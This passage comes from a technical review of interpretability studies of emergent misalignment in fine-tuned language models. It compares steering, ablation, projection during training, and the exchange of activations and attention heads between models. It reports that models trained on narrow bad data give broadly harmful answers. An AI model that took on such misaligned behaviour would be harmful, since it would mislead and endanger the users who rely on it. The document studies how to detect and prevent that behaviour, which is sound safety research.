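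A comparison at one dose cannot distinguish a vector that needs a larger dose from one whose effect is smaller at any dose. Pharmacologists call the first a difference in potency and the second a difference in efficacy. For each of five combinations of model and steering task, Pinto found that the ratio of the agent's response to the chat response was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. In one case it ranged from 10.05 down to 0.84. Pinto compared two settings for one vector, but the same arithmetic applies to two vectors in one model. Suppose one unit-length vector matches the direction that later layers respond to, while another has a cosine of 0.8 with it and the rest of that vector has no effect. The second vector's curve will reach the same height as the first's but need 1.25 times the dose. A sideways shift between the curves is therefore compatible with a common output stage.

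Two or three doses may still be too few. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits and found dose-response curves of very different shapes. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the dose and then dropped sharply. Eagerness to use tools got worse at moderate doses before the model settled into a new pattern at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour without replacing it.

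At least one steering dose should be about as large as the activation differences that occur naturally in the model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, scrambled the worked examples in prompts, then steered a Llama model to translate from English to Spanish and a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense. Their vectors produced 82% and 54% of the effect of copying in the correct activations at every later layer. But the vectors were 26 and 77 times longer than the typical difference between the activations on scrambled and correct prompts. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to that typical length, the effect fell below 2% in both models. Steering at the original strength may activate pathways that are normally inactive.

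The last control is a direction for some other misbehaviour, such as sycophancy. It is needed because a random vector is a weak control if a model responds to almost any meaningful direction. When Shih and colleagues compared vectors of equal length, their Qwen model responded slightly more to a vector built for a different task than to the right one, though much less to a random vector. Their Llama model responded only to the right one. If a sycophancy direction lowers B's misalignment as much as A's misalignment direction does, the match between A and B is weak evidence of a shared mechanism specific to misalignment. This control is reasonable to ask for because even closely related behaviours can have separable directions. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering Qwen3-30B along a direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often it endorsed users' false claims and left its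 agreement with true ones almost untouched. Steering along a direction for genuine agreement mainly affected its agreement with true claims, though the separation was less sharp.

### Are steering vectors unique?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that behaviour cannot single out one steering vector. Adding a vector $v$ to the activation with a small strength $\alpha$ changes the model's output by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each dimension of the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some nonzero vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have approximately the same effect. Testing more prompts will not distinguish the two vectors if $v_0$ does not change the output on those prompts either.

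They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed $v$ from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added a random unit vector at right angles to it, and steered with both the original and the altered vector on 100 new prompts. Automatic classifiers scored the outputs. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

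This result is much weaker than it sounds. Because $v + v_\perp$ still contains all of $v$, the experiment would come out the same way if $v$ were the only cause of the trait and every orthogonal direction had no effect. The added vector also had length 1 regardless of the length of $v$, so it may have been small compared with $v$.

In an appendix, the added vectors are as long as $v$, and they have a large effect on the output. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the output logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the orthogonal vector moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this second shift is only about 0.7 times the distance between steering with $v$ and steering with a random vector. But geometry alone would give a ratio of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ if all directions had equal effects, because replacing $v$ with a random vector of equal length both removes $v$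 and adds the new vector.

The more telling experiment compares $v$ with a vector obtained by a different method, the main axis along which the activations vary. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d never rose above about 0.25. Unlike a test that adds to $v$, this comparison does not hold $v$ fixed. But it compares the two vectors' effects only with each other, not with unsteered text, so a small d could also mean that both vectors barely change the trait. This explanation is hard to dismiss for sentiment in Llama, where vectors pointing in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) gave nearly the same result. Other results fit the thesis poorly. Across 50 orthogonal vectors, the average d for sentiment was 0.29 in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama, above the paper's own threshold, and in a test across several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness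 and agreeableness.

A stricter test would replace $v$ with a vector orthogonal to it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors that improve reasoning. It trained two new vectors constrained to be orthogonal to the original, and neither matched the original's performance. This is evidence against the idea that almost any direction would work, though two failures don't prove that no orthogonal vector could match the original.

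The mathematical point still holds, and the toy models show how it affects the criterion. Their output stage reads only $w$, so steering with $(0,0,1)$, $(1,1,1)$ or $(5,-3,1)$ has the same effect, although the first and last have a cosine of 0.17. A low cosine between two models' directions therefore does not prove that their mechanisms differ, and equal steering effects show at most that the directions match in the part that later layers read. Cheng and colleagues found signs of such a common part in their refusal vectors. Setting 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero preserved most of its effect, and the same small set of dimensions was important across the different methods.

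Ablation is a stricter test than steering because a projection depends on the whole vector. Removing $(0,0,1)$ or $(1,1,1)$ from the activation $(1,1,1)$ brings $w$ to 0 and the logit to −2. Removing $(5,-3,1)$ leaves $w$ at 32/35, so the logit falls only from 2 to 1.66. A donor's direction can therefore steer the starting model perfectly and still fail the ablation test in B because of parts that play no role in the behaviour. A researcher should try to remove those parts and ablate what remains before concluding from such a failure that A and B work differently.

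## What steering and ablation show in emergently misaligned models

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found that ablating a misalignment direction taken from one misaligned fine-tune removed most of the misalignment in others too. This result made a single, general misalignment direction a popular explanation of emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) write in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that Soligo's team extracted the direction from a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a rank-1 adapter, steered the starting model with it, and ablated it in that fine-tune and two others.

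Nadaf reports that removing the layer-24 direction at every layer cut the donor's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it only at layer 24 left 4%. In the two other fine-tunes, which had different training data and protocols, removing the same direction eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment. Cosine similarities between the fine-tunes' own directions were above 0.8 at all but four layers.

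The transfer ratio $T$ is high in these results. A model's own direction can remove at most all of its misalignment, so $T$ must have been at least 0.90 in one target and 0.78 in the other. But as both Nadaf and Drake and Eberstadt point out, every fine-tune came from the same released checkpoint. The experiment therefore compares small changes to one network, and the agreement may be due as much to that network as to the fine-tuning.

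The direction also seems to lie downstream of what training changed. A rank-1 adapter writes a single vector into the residual stream, and Nadaf reports that this vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. When Soligo and colleagues removed the misalignment direction from the adapter's update, misaligned answers fell only from 17% to 13%. Later layers apparently turn what the adapter writes into the direction that the misbehaviour depends on. Two adapters could therefore write unrelated vectors that later layers turn into the same direction, much as the two toy models set $w$ from different features. We also can't tell from a shared direction which attention heads write it, which Haseeb and Tahir investigated by copying heads' outputs between models.

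Soligo and colleagues themselves cautioned that the success of one direction does not rule out a more complex representation. Other experiments in which researchers removed a direction or subspace from a finished model support their caution:

| Target | What the researchers removed | Share of misalignment removed |
|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues' donor, Qwen2.5-14B | Its own direction, at every layer | 99% |
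| Li and colleagues' medical fine-tune, Olmo-3.1-32B | Its own direction, layer 32 | 71% |
| Drake and Eberstadt's fine-tune on overtly harmful data, Qwen2.5 | Its own direction | 52% |
| Nadaf's fine-tune, Qwen2.5-14B | A subspace taken from the starting model | 36% |

The judges and questions differed, so the shares are only roughly comparable, but they still limit what a match can prove. If ablating B's own direction removes half of its misalignment, ablating a donor's direction can remove just as much even if completely different mechanisms produce the other half in the two models.

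### Advice and code

Li and colleagues argue that the direction depends on the training data and is not general. The medical, financial and extreme-sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice. To test whether this shared format mattered, they rewrote datasets in another format while keeping the content. One dataset contains unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music.

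They then compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different datasets, using Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Starting model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
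| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Training on bad medical advice and training on odd tastes in music produced almost the same direction when both datasets were formatted as ordinary chat. Training on the same medical advice in two different formats produced much less similar directions. The similarity therefore tracks the format of the data at least as closely as its harmfulness.

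A low cosine is still weak evidence of different causes, since a model trained on code may write its harmful answers differently. The code versions of the datasets also caused 52.5% less misalignment on average, which leaves fewer misaligned answers for estimating a direction. Any resulting noise would pull cosines towards zero. Noise is a less convincing explanation for a cosine that is negative at every layer, although neighbouring layers are not independent measurements.

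### When ablation makes a model worse

Li and colleagues' donor test is better evidence because it intervenes on a model. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the medical fine-tune more than tripled its rate of misaligned answers, to 15.28%. If the direction were irrelevant to the medical fine-tune, ablating it should have changed little.

Ablation sets the activation's coordinate along a direction to zero, and zero isn't always a harmless value. Suppose later layers respond to the component of the activation $h$ along some direction $r$, and that more of it means more misalignment. Ablating $\hat v$ changes that component by

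$$-(h\cdot\hat v)(r\cdot\hat v),$$

which is positive whenever the two factors have opposite signs. If $\hat v$ opposes misalignment in the medical model and the activation has a positive coordinate along it, ablation removes a brake. But if $\hat v$ promotes misalignment and the coordinate is negative, ablation raises the coordinate to zero and so acts like steering towards misalignment. The insecure-code direction would then have the same kind of effect in both models, and they might share part of an output stage even though $T$ is about −3.4. Steering the medical model a short way along the direction, forwards and backwards, would distinguish these two cases.

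Under either explanation, at least two directions influence misalignment in the medical model. Its own direction and the insecure-code direction are almost at right angles, so removing one should barely change the component along the other. Alternatively, the ablation may have damaged something unrelated, such as the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The comparison did not include ablating a random direction, which could have exposed such damage.

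The result refutes the idea that a direction from any misaligned model can repair any other. It is much weaker evidence on whether these two models share a mechanism, because it involves one donor, one target and one layer. The medical direction might work well in the insecure-code model, and a different layer might give a different result. It would also help to test a donor that ought to succeed, such as the financial direction, with its cosine of 0.77. If that direction reduced misalignment in the medical model, we would know that ablation with a donor's direction can work in Olmo, and the failure of the insecure-code direction would be stronger evidence against a shared mechanism.

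### Training method and starting point

Emergent misalignment depends on the training method as well as the data. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code with either a rank-32 LoRA adapter or full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time, compared with 0.34% for the fully fine-tuned models. LoRA moved the activations slightly towards the misalignment direction (a cosine of 0.11), while full fine-tuning moved them away from it (−0.10).

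Whether the activations move towards or away from the direction depends on the text used for the measurement. On answers unrelated to emergent misalignment, both methods moved the activations away from the direction, and full fine-tuning moved them further. The fully fine-tuned models show that training on identical data need not push a model towards the direction, but they rarely misbehaved, so they are not examples of a second mechanism for misalignment.

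Drake and Eberstadt also went beyond Soligo and colleagues' single checkpoint by taking a direction from one model and adding it to another that shared only its pretraining. Misaligned answers rose to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small but not trivial, given that LoRA training on insecure code produced only 3.41%. This suggests that at least part of the direction's effect originates in pretraining.

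A related kind of misbehaviour hardly spreads. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four models on acceptable advice, such as choosing animals by sex for breeding. The rate of misaligned answers about gender equality among humans rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, but the rate on the standard questions for emergent misalignment stayed at or below 2%. Bakman and colleagues isolated a vector for the misbehaviour in each domain they studied. This isn't emergent misalignment, but it shows that a vector for misbehaviour need not be a general one.

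The findings of Soligo and colleagues and of Li and colleagues are compatible if the starting model already contains a representation that many kinds of bad data can activate, and if the data and training method determine how much the fine-tuned model relies on it. Nadaf's experiments test whether the starting model contains such a representation.

### A subspace found before fine-tuning

A direction taken from a misaligned model could be a by-product of that model's training. To avoid this, Nadaf extracted a subspace from the starting model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the contrast between reckless and careful speakers, and fixed the subspace before fine-tuning any models.

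Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while projecting the subspace out of the residual stream on every forward pass. Over three random seeds and 2,100 answers, 27.7% of answers were misaligned without the projection and none were with it. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so garbled text does not explain the drop. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left the misalignment rate at 27.5%. The original subspace overlapped considerably with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, but the rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf repeated the experiment with that overlap removed.

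Adding the subspace to the starting model had the opposite effect. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any dose. At the highest of these doses, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tune on seven of the eight standard questions.

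Projecting the subspace out of an already misaligned model worked much less well. It removed 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while projecting out a random subspace removed none. Preventing misalignment from forming and stopping its expression are therefore different tests, and the evidence for the subspace is much stronger on the first. The finished model may produce the same behaviour in other ways, or ablation may be less effective after training. Nadaf's data do not distinguish between these explanations.

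Projection during training achieved the perfect 0.0% result, but the model also lost its narrow trained behaviour, giving bad advice in the training domain. Nadaf had required the score for that behaviour to stay within 5 points, and it fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This score comes from the same alignment judgements as the main result, so it isn't independent evidence of what went wrong. But it makes the 0.0% less impressive, because a model that doesn't learn to give bad advice from its training has nothing to generalize. The projection may have removed the model's ability to play a reckless character at all, and Nadaf did not run the test that would have checked this.

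Nadaf also applied the projection to the weight gradient, so that training could not write along the subspace but the model could still use it in its activations. Misalignment barely changed, at 26.6% of answers compared with 26.7% without the restriction, and the model still learned most of the narrow task. As with Soligo and colleagues' adapter, what training writes into the model can differ from what the behaviour depends on.

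Nadaf also projected the subspace out of the weights of a model that had already been fine-tuned. Injecting the direction at the same dose still brought the misbehaviour back, and about 97% of the subspace extracted from the edited model lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to remove. Removing a direction from some weights evidently does not guarantee that the network will stop producing it.

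Steering a model away from the misalignment direction during training can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B, across three seeds at each size. Steering with random directions left the rate at or below its usual level. According to Nadaf, they explain that the push drives the coordinate along the direction below zero and the optimizer compensates. Projection only holds the coordinate at zero. The result of an intervention during training therefore depends on how the optimizer responds as well as on what the direction does.

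Nadaf's comparison of the medical, financial and sports models bears on whether separate fine-tunes use the same structure. The models agreed closely at all 24 layers measured, with agreement never falling below 0.84. The effects of training also carried over between domains. Nadaf measured the margin by which a misaligned answer was more probable than an aligned one, in nats (units of log-probability). Training on financial advice raised this margin by 51 nats on medical questions, and training on medical advice raised it by 11 nats on financial questions.

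The three models' activations agree, but their upstream causes could still differ, because comparing activations does not test an exchange between models. A direct test would ablate the subspace in all three finished models and compare the results with those of ablating each model's own direction. The subspace comes from their common starting model, so it is not biased towards any of them.

### Features with the same name

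In 2025, Wang and colleagues also looked for a shared cause of misalignment among sparse autoencoder features in GPT-4o. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, compared each feature's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then steered with each of these and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in several fine-tunes.

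Because all of these fine-tunes came from GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues could intervene on the same direction in each one. The toxic-persona feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined, which supports a common cause. But the models differed in which other features became more active. Training on obviously bad advice increased the activity of features for sarcasm, while training on subtly bad advice increased the activity of one for understatement. The insecure-code model had the most distinctive combination, consistent with Li and colleagues' later results.

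In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained versions of each on harmful and harmless answers in medicine, law and security, and looked for features that were more active in the harmful version. For each model, they picked about 30 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, choosing from the 200 largest increases and 200 largest decreases in activity per domain.

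About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment when added to the original model. In Gemma 3, adding a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. The strongest feature in Qwen reached 16%, below the 25% listed for fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same pools almost never caused misalignment, averaging 0.2% or less in the three models tested, so the effect depended on which features were added.

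The features that best induced misalignment were often poor at suppressing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that induced it most strongly failed to repair the misaligned models across domains. A different Gemma 2 feature, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, cut misalignment to about 1%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches whatever drives misalignment in that model. If so, a direction can cause misbehaviour in the starting model even though the fine-tuned model relies on a different direction.

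Suppressing misalignment can also mislead us about its cause. Adding a feature for "polite uncertainty markers" to Gemma 2 cut misalignment after medical training from 27.5% to 1.25%. Pushing a model strongly towards a cautious style probably suppresses harmful answers whatever their cause. It seems unlikely that the model had become misaligned mainly because it lacked polite hedging.

All four models gained activity in features with similar descriptions, such as jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than exchanging the features would be, because a description summarizes the texts on which a feature is active and gives little information about how later layers use it. Most of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected based on their descriptions did not induce misalignment. Even those that did could have very different effects. Gemma 2's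 three strongest features produced dreams of world domination, rigid rules about gender and calls for collective action. Two models can each have a "toxic persona" feature that is active for the same villains but affects different behaviour in each model. Putting one model's feature into the other, and comparing its effect with that of the second model's own feature, would test what the feature does.

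That exchange is harder between model families because their activations have no common coordinates. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports an attempt with small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models trained on insecure code. Syed fitted a linear map from each model's activations to each of the others' and used these maps to transfer the misalignment directions. In six of the twelve pairs, subtracting the transferred direction substantially reduced the target model's misbehaviour, by 13 to 46 answers out of 115.

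Random directions, or directions at right angles to the transferred one, had effects comparable to the transferred direction's. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that a misalignment direction is shared across families, although without these controls it would have seemed to. The models' own directions passed the same controls in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, and the result in Gemma was borderline. Syed's measure of misbehaviour was also narrow, since it counted code or references to insecure programming in answers to questions unrelated to code.

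### Misalignment through other directions

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used autoencoder features to prevent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and found 20 features at layer 20 that could cause misalignment in the starting model and reduce it in the fine-tuned model. They then trained the model again with a penalty whenever one of these features moved beyond its value in the starting model, in the direction associated with misalignment. A moderate penalty cut misaligned answers from 40% to 21%. A very strong one cut them to 2.8% but left 12% of answers incoherent.

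Penalizing the same 20 features in six other training domains, including vulnerable code, reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while the bad advice or code that the models were supposed to learn declined by only about 4%. Penalizing random features did not have this effect. These results are among the better evidence for a shared cause, and they avoid the main weakness of Nadaf's projection, which abolished the narrow behaviour. They also count against a simple division between advice and code, although a set of 20 features in Llama is a broader target than a single direction in Olmo.

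But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. They considered whether layers after the blocked one had learned to get around the penalty, but freezing layers 21 to 32 did not stop the return. Replacing the layer 20 activation with the starting model's for every generated token did eliminate the misalignment, so its source lay at or before layer 20. They searched there again and found more features that could steer misalignment. Penalizing the old and new features together kept the misalignment rate consistently lower.

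This comes close to showing directly that one starting model and one dataset can lead to similar misbehaviour by more than one route. An ordinary fine-tune and one trained for longer under the penalty would have the same data and layer and give much the same harmful answers, but ablating the original 20 features might repair only the ordinary one. However, the new features may point in nearly the same directions as the old ones, because an autoencoder can divide one direction among several features. To help settle this, a researcher could ablate the whole space spanned by the original 20 features in the model whose misalignment had returned. If the model stayed misaligned, it must have been using directions outside that space.

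## Exchanging activations between two models

A steering vector is an average, so a researcher adds the same vector on every prompt. An exchange of activations uses the particular value that the donor computes on each prompt. The researcher runs donor A and target B on the same input $x$, takes the value of some component $S$ in A, and puts it in place of B's own value:

$$h^B_S(x) \leftarrow h^A_S(x)$$

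B then finishes the computation. This procedure is an interchange intervention between two models. If $S$ has the same function in both, B should continue as if it had computed the value itself.

Exchanging activations is a stricter test than steering because it removes B's own value, so the donor's value has to supply everything that later layers use from that component, at every token. The donor's value is also a size that a trained model produces, which avoids the oversized vectors that can make steering misleading.

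Exchanging activations can distinguish the two toy models that steering and ablation could not. In model A, $w$ depends on the speaker, while in model B it depends on the topic. On a prompt where a villain discusses a harmless topic, A computes $w = 1$ and B computes $w = 0$. Copying A's value into B raises B's logit from −2 to 2, so B now usually misbehaves. The two models would answer this prompt differently even without an exchange, but the exchange shows that the difference comes from $w$. This works only on prompts where $w$ differs between the models. If the prompts include only villains discussing harmful topics, $w$ is the same in both models and exchanging it has no effect.

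Some exchanges succeed trivially. If a researcher replaces B's whole residual stream near the last layer, B will output A's answer. An exchange also changes nothing if fine-tuning left the component as it was in the starting model. To rule this out, a researcher needs a third condition, in which B receives the starting model's value. If that works as well as A's value, the exchange is not evidence about misalignment.

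A model that receives activations from another model can also behave like neither of them. In *Represented but misread* (2026), copying activations from a post-trained model into its base model lowered the base model's score on one measure to −0.48, although the post-trained model scored −0.04. Copied activations can therefore have a large effect in the target that they did not have in the donor.

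Exchanging activations also does not identify which weights training changed, because a head with unchanged weights will give a different output if its input has changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats exchanged activations as evidence about where information flows and collects, and tests the changed weights separately.

### Exchanges with the starting model

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged activations between misaligned fine-tunes and their starting models. When a transformer attends to an earlier token, it reads two vectors computed for that token, a key and a value, which it stores in a cache for reuse. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through these vectors. Swapping the cache therefore replaces everything one model has computed about the prompt with what the other has computed.

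The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the medical, financial and sports datasets, among others. When the starting model generated its answer using a fine-tune's cache, it showed much of the fine-tune's misalignment. For Qwen2.5-7B, the medical fine-tune gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the starting model never did. With the fine-tune's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far, the starting model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. A fine-tune using the starting model's cache lost most of its misalignment.

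The effect was concentrated at a few positions, mainly the fixed tokens that mark where the system prompt, the user's turn and the answer begin. The last token before the answer was especially important. The fixed tokens were identical in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning may act like learned steering applied at those positions.

This is some evidence for a common output stage, because one unmodified model can turn the caches of differently trained fine-tunes into harmful answers. It does not show that the caches are interchangeable between fine-tunes. Testing that would require putting the financial model's cache into the medical model. A cache also holds so much information that a successful swap reveals little about which components matter.

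### Three attention heads in all three models

Haseeb and Tahir studied single attention heads and also exchanged activations between fine-tunes. They first needed a layer at which to measure each head's effect. On all ten prompts they checked, each fine-tune's residual stream at layer 23 was closer to its misalignment direction than the starting model's was. The average difference in cosine similarity was 0.076 for the medical model, 0.087 for finance and 0.073 for sports.

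They then ranked the heads in the earlier layers by patching each one into the starting model. If $h^0$ is the starting model's residual stream at layer 23 and $h^{0 \leftarrow H}$ is the same stream with head $H$ patched, the head's score is

$$R(H) = \cos(h^{0 \leftarrow H}, \hat v) - \cos(h^0, \hat v),$$

averaged over 50 prompts, where $\hat v$ is the fine-tune's misalignment direction.

Three heads were in the top five for every fine-tune: heads 1 and 4 of layer 21, and head 3 of layer 18 (counting from zero). Each pair of models also had seven of their top ten heads in common. If each model's top five were drawn at random from the 368 candidates, the three lists would share about 0.001 heads on average. Even if the draws were limited to heads in layers 17 to 22, the average would be about 0.01.

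A stronger rival explanation than chance is that a head writing large vectors just below layer 23 might rank highly after almost any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth model on good medical advice. Ranking its heads against the same misalignment directions would help to test this explanation, but they report no such ranking.

To test whether the heads affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the starting model's while the model wrote its answers. Both models read the same text at each step. The researchers used nine new prompts with 16 answers each, and ten sets of randomly chosen heads from the same layers as controls.

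| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, unmodified | Top five heads reverted | Random heads reverted (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Reverting the chosen heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the finance and sports models and 41% in the medical model. Each chosen set reduced misalignment more than all ten of its random sets did, and the number of coherent answers rose slightly in every model, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The medical result is the least secure because random heads also reduced misalignment in that model, and the 95% interval for the difference between chosen and random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points.

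An earlier measurement by Haseeb and Tahir fits this pattern. Copying all five heads into the starting model at once reproduced roughly half of the shift towards the misalignment direction for finance and sports, but only about a fifth for medical. The medical model apparently depends more on components outside its top five heads.

These are substantial effects for five heads out of 576. But only three of the five heads in each set are common to all three models, so we can't tell how much of the fall in misalignment is due to the shared heads. The exchange test isolates the shared heads.

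### The recovery ratio

For the exchange, Haseeb and Tahir used fixed responses instead of generated ones, with one misaligned and one aligned response for each of the nine test prompts. They ran a model on both responses and recorded its preference margin $S$, the average log-probability per token of the misaligned response minus that of the aligned response. The higher the margin, the more the model favors the misaligned response.

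They measured the margin in the unmodified target ($S_B$), in the target with the starting model's outputs at the three shared heads ($S_{B \leftarrow 0}$), and in the target with the donor's outputs there ($S_{B \leftarrow A}$). The recovery ratio compares the donor's effect with that of the target's own heads:

$$\mathcal{R}_{A \to B} = \frac{S_{B \leftarrow A} - S_{B \leftarrow 0}}{S_B - S_{B \leftarrow 0}}$$

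A ratio of 1 means the donor's heads shift the margin as far as the target's own heads do, and a ratio of 0 means they shift it no further than the starting model's heads do. Including $S_{B \leftarrow 0}$ also removes any agreement that arises only because all the models read the same responses.

Take the medical model as donor and the finance model as target. The finance model's average margin is 0.013. It falls to −0.107 with the starting model's heads and recovers to −0.037 with the medical model's heads. From these averages,

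$$\frac{-0.037 - (-0.107)}{0.013 - (-0.107)} = \frac{0.070}{0.120} \approx 0.58.$$

Haseeb and Tahir report 0.59 because they calculate a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios, which range from 0.29 to 1.21. The 95% interval for the mean is 0.42 to 0.81. On average, the medical heads have a little over half the effect of the finance model's own heads.

That average covers eight prompts. The ninth was excluded under a rule for very small effects, because the finance model's own heads changed the margin by less than 0.01. The medical heads changed the margin on that prompt by about 0.06, so including it would have pushed the average ratio above 1. The exclusion is sensible, but the ratio is unstable when the target model's own effect is small.

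The raw shifts are easier to interpret. Subtracting the margin with the starting model's heads from the margin with each donor's heads gives the following averages:

| Source of the three heads | In the medical model | In the finance model | In the sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Finance | 0.058 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Sports | 0.055 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

The finance and sports heads are nearly interchangeable. The medical heads have a weaker effect in the finance and sports models, but in the medical model, heads from all three models have nearly the same effect. The effect of a head's output evidently depends on the model that receives it as well as the one that computed it.

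On one prompt, reverting the three heads to the starting model's outputs makes each fine-tune favour the misaligned response more rather than less. Every donor reproduced this reversal in every target. This is better evidence than the averages because it suggests that the heads' outputs correspond on individual prompts, although a fixed vector can also have opposite effects on different prompts.

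### How far the exchange test goes

The exchange covers only part of the misalignment. On a separate set of ten prompts, fine-tuning raised the preference margin by about 0.29 in each model. The three heads' own effects of 0.057 to 0.120 suggest that they account for a fifth to two fifths of that increase, if the two sets of prompts are comparable. Most of the change lies outside these heads, and the exchange doesn't show whether the models share that part.

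The margin also measures preferences between fixed responses rather than misbehaviour itself. The first few words of a response may determine whether the model gives a harmful answer, but the margin averages over the whole response and would dilute such an effect. Two sets of head outputs could also shift the margin equally while changing different words. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their exchange does not establish equivalent effects during free generation. They had already reverted heads in that setting, so a natural next experiment would be to repeat the procedure with another fine-tune as donor.

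The medical model wrote every response pair, so the test would understate the role of the finance model's heads if they mainly promote the kind of harmful answer the finance model tends to write. The test also used only nine prompts, and more answers per prompt would not make up for that. Each dataset had only one training run, and all runs began from the same model, so these results don't show whether a second medical fine-tune would use the same heads.

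The exchange also lacks a harmless donor, such as the model trained on good medical advice. If that model's heads recovered as much as the finance model's, the ratio would reflect a general effect of fine-tuning on advice. Haseeb and Tahir did revert the medical model's five heads in this harmless model, and its margin hardly moved (from −0.151 to −0.147), so those heads do not affect the preference in a well-behaved model. But this experiment does not test the harmless model as a donor.

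A larger gap is that no experiment checked whether the same heads also carry other traits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives reason to think they might. It identified the important heads and MLPs for six tasks, such as addition and answering science questions, in five models. With the paper's main method, ablating a task's own components reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the components for a different task. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the few attention heads shared by all the tasks had general-purpose roles.

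Li and Subramani found most of the overlap in MLPs, which Haseeb and Tahir did not rank, so the comparison isn't exact. But the overlap shows that a component can recur reliably and matter a great deal without being specific to the behaviour under study. The cache experiments support this, since the fixed prompt tokens that carried misalignment also carried harmless habits, such as always answering in German. A researcher could fine-tune the same Qwen model to be sarcastic or to write in lower case, then see whether the three heads rank highest again. If they did, they would look more like a general channel for learned dispositions than part of a mechanism for misalignment.

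### Model stitching

To exchange activations between model families, which have no common coordinates, a researcher has to learn a map first. The best-known approach is model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, the stitch. If $f_{\le i}$ is the donor up to layer $i$ and $g_{>j}$ is the target after layer $j$, the combined network is

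$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}.$$

Researchers train only $T$, usually a linear map plus a constant, and keep both networks frozen. If the combined model performs about as well as the target alone, they have often concluded that the two layers represent similar information.

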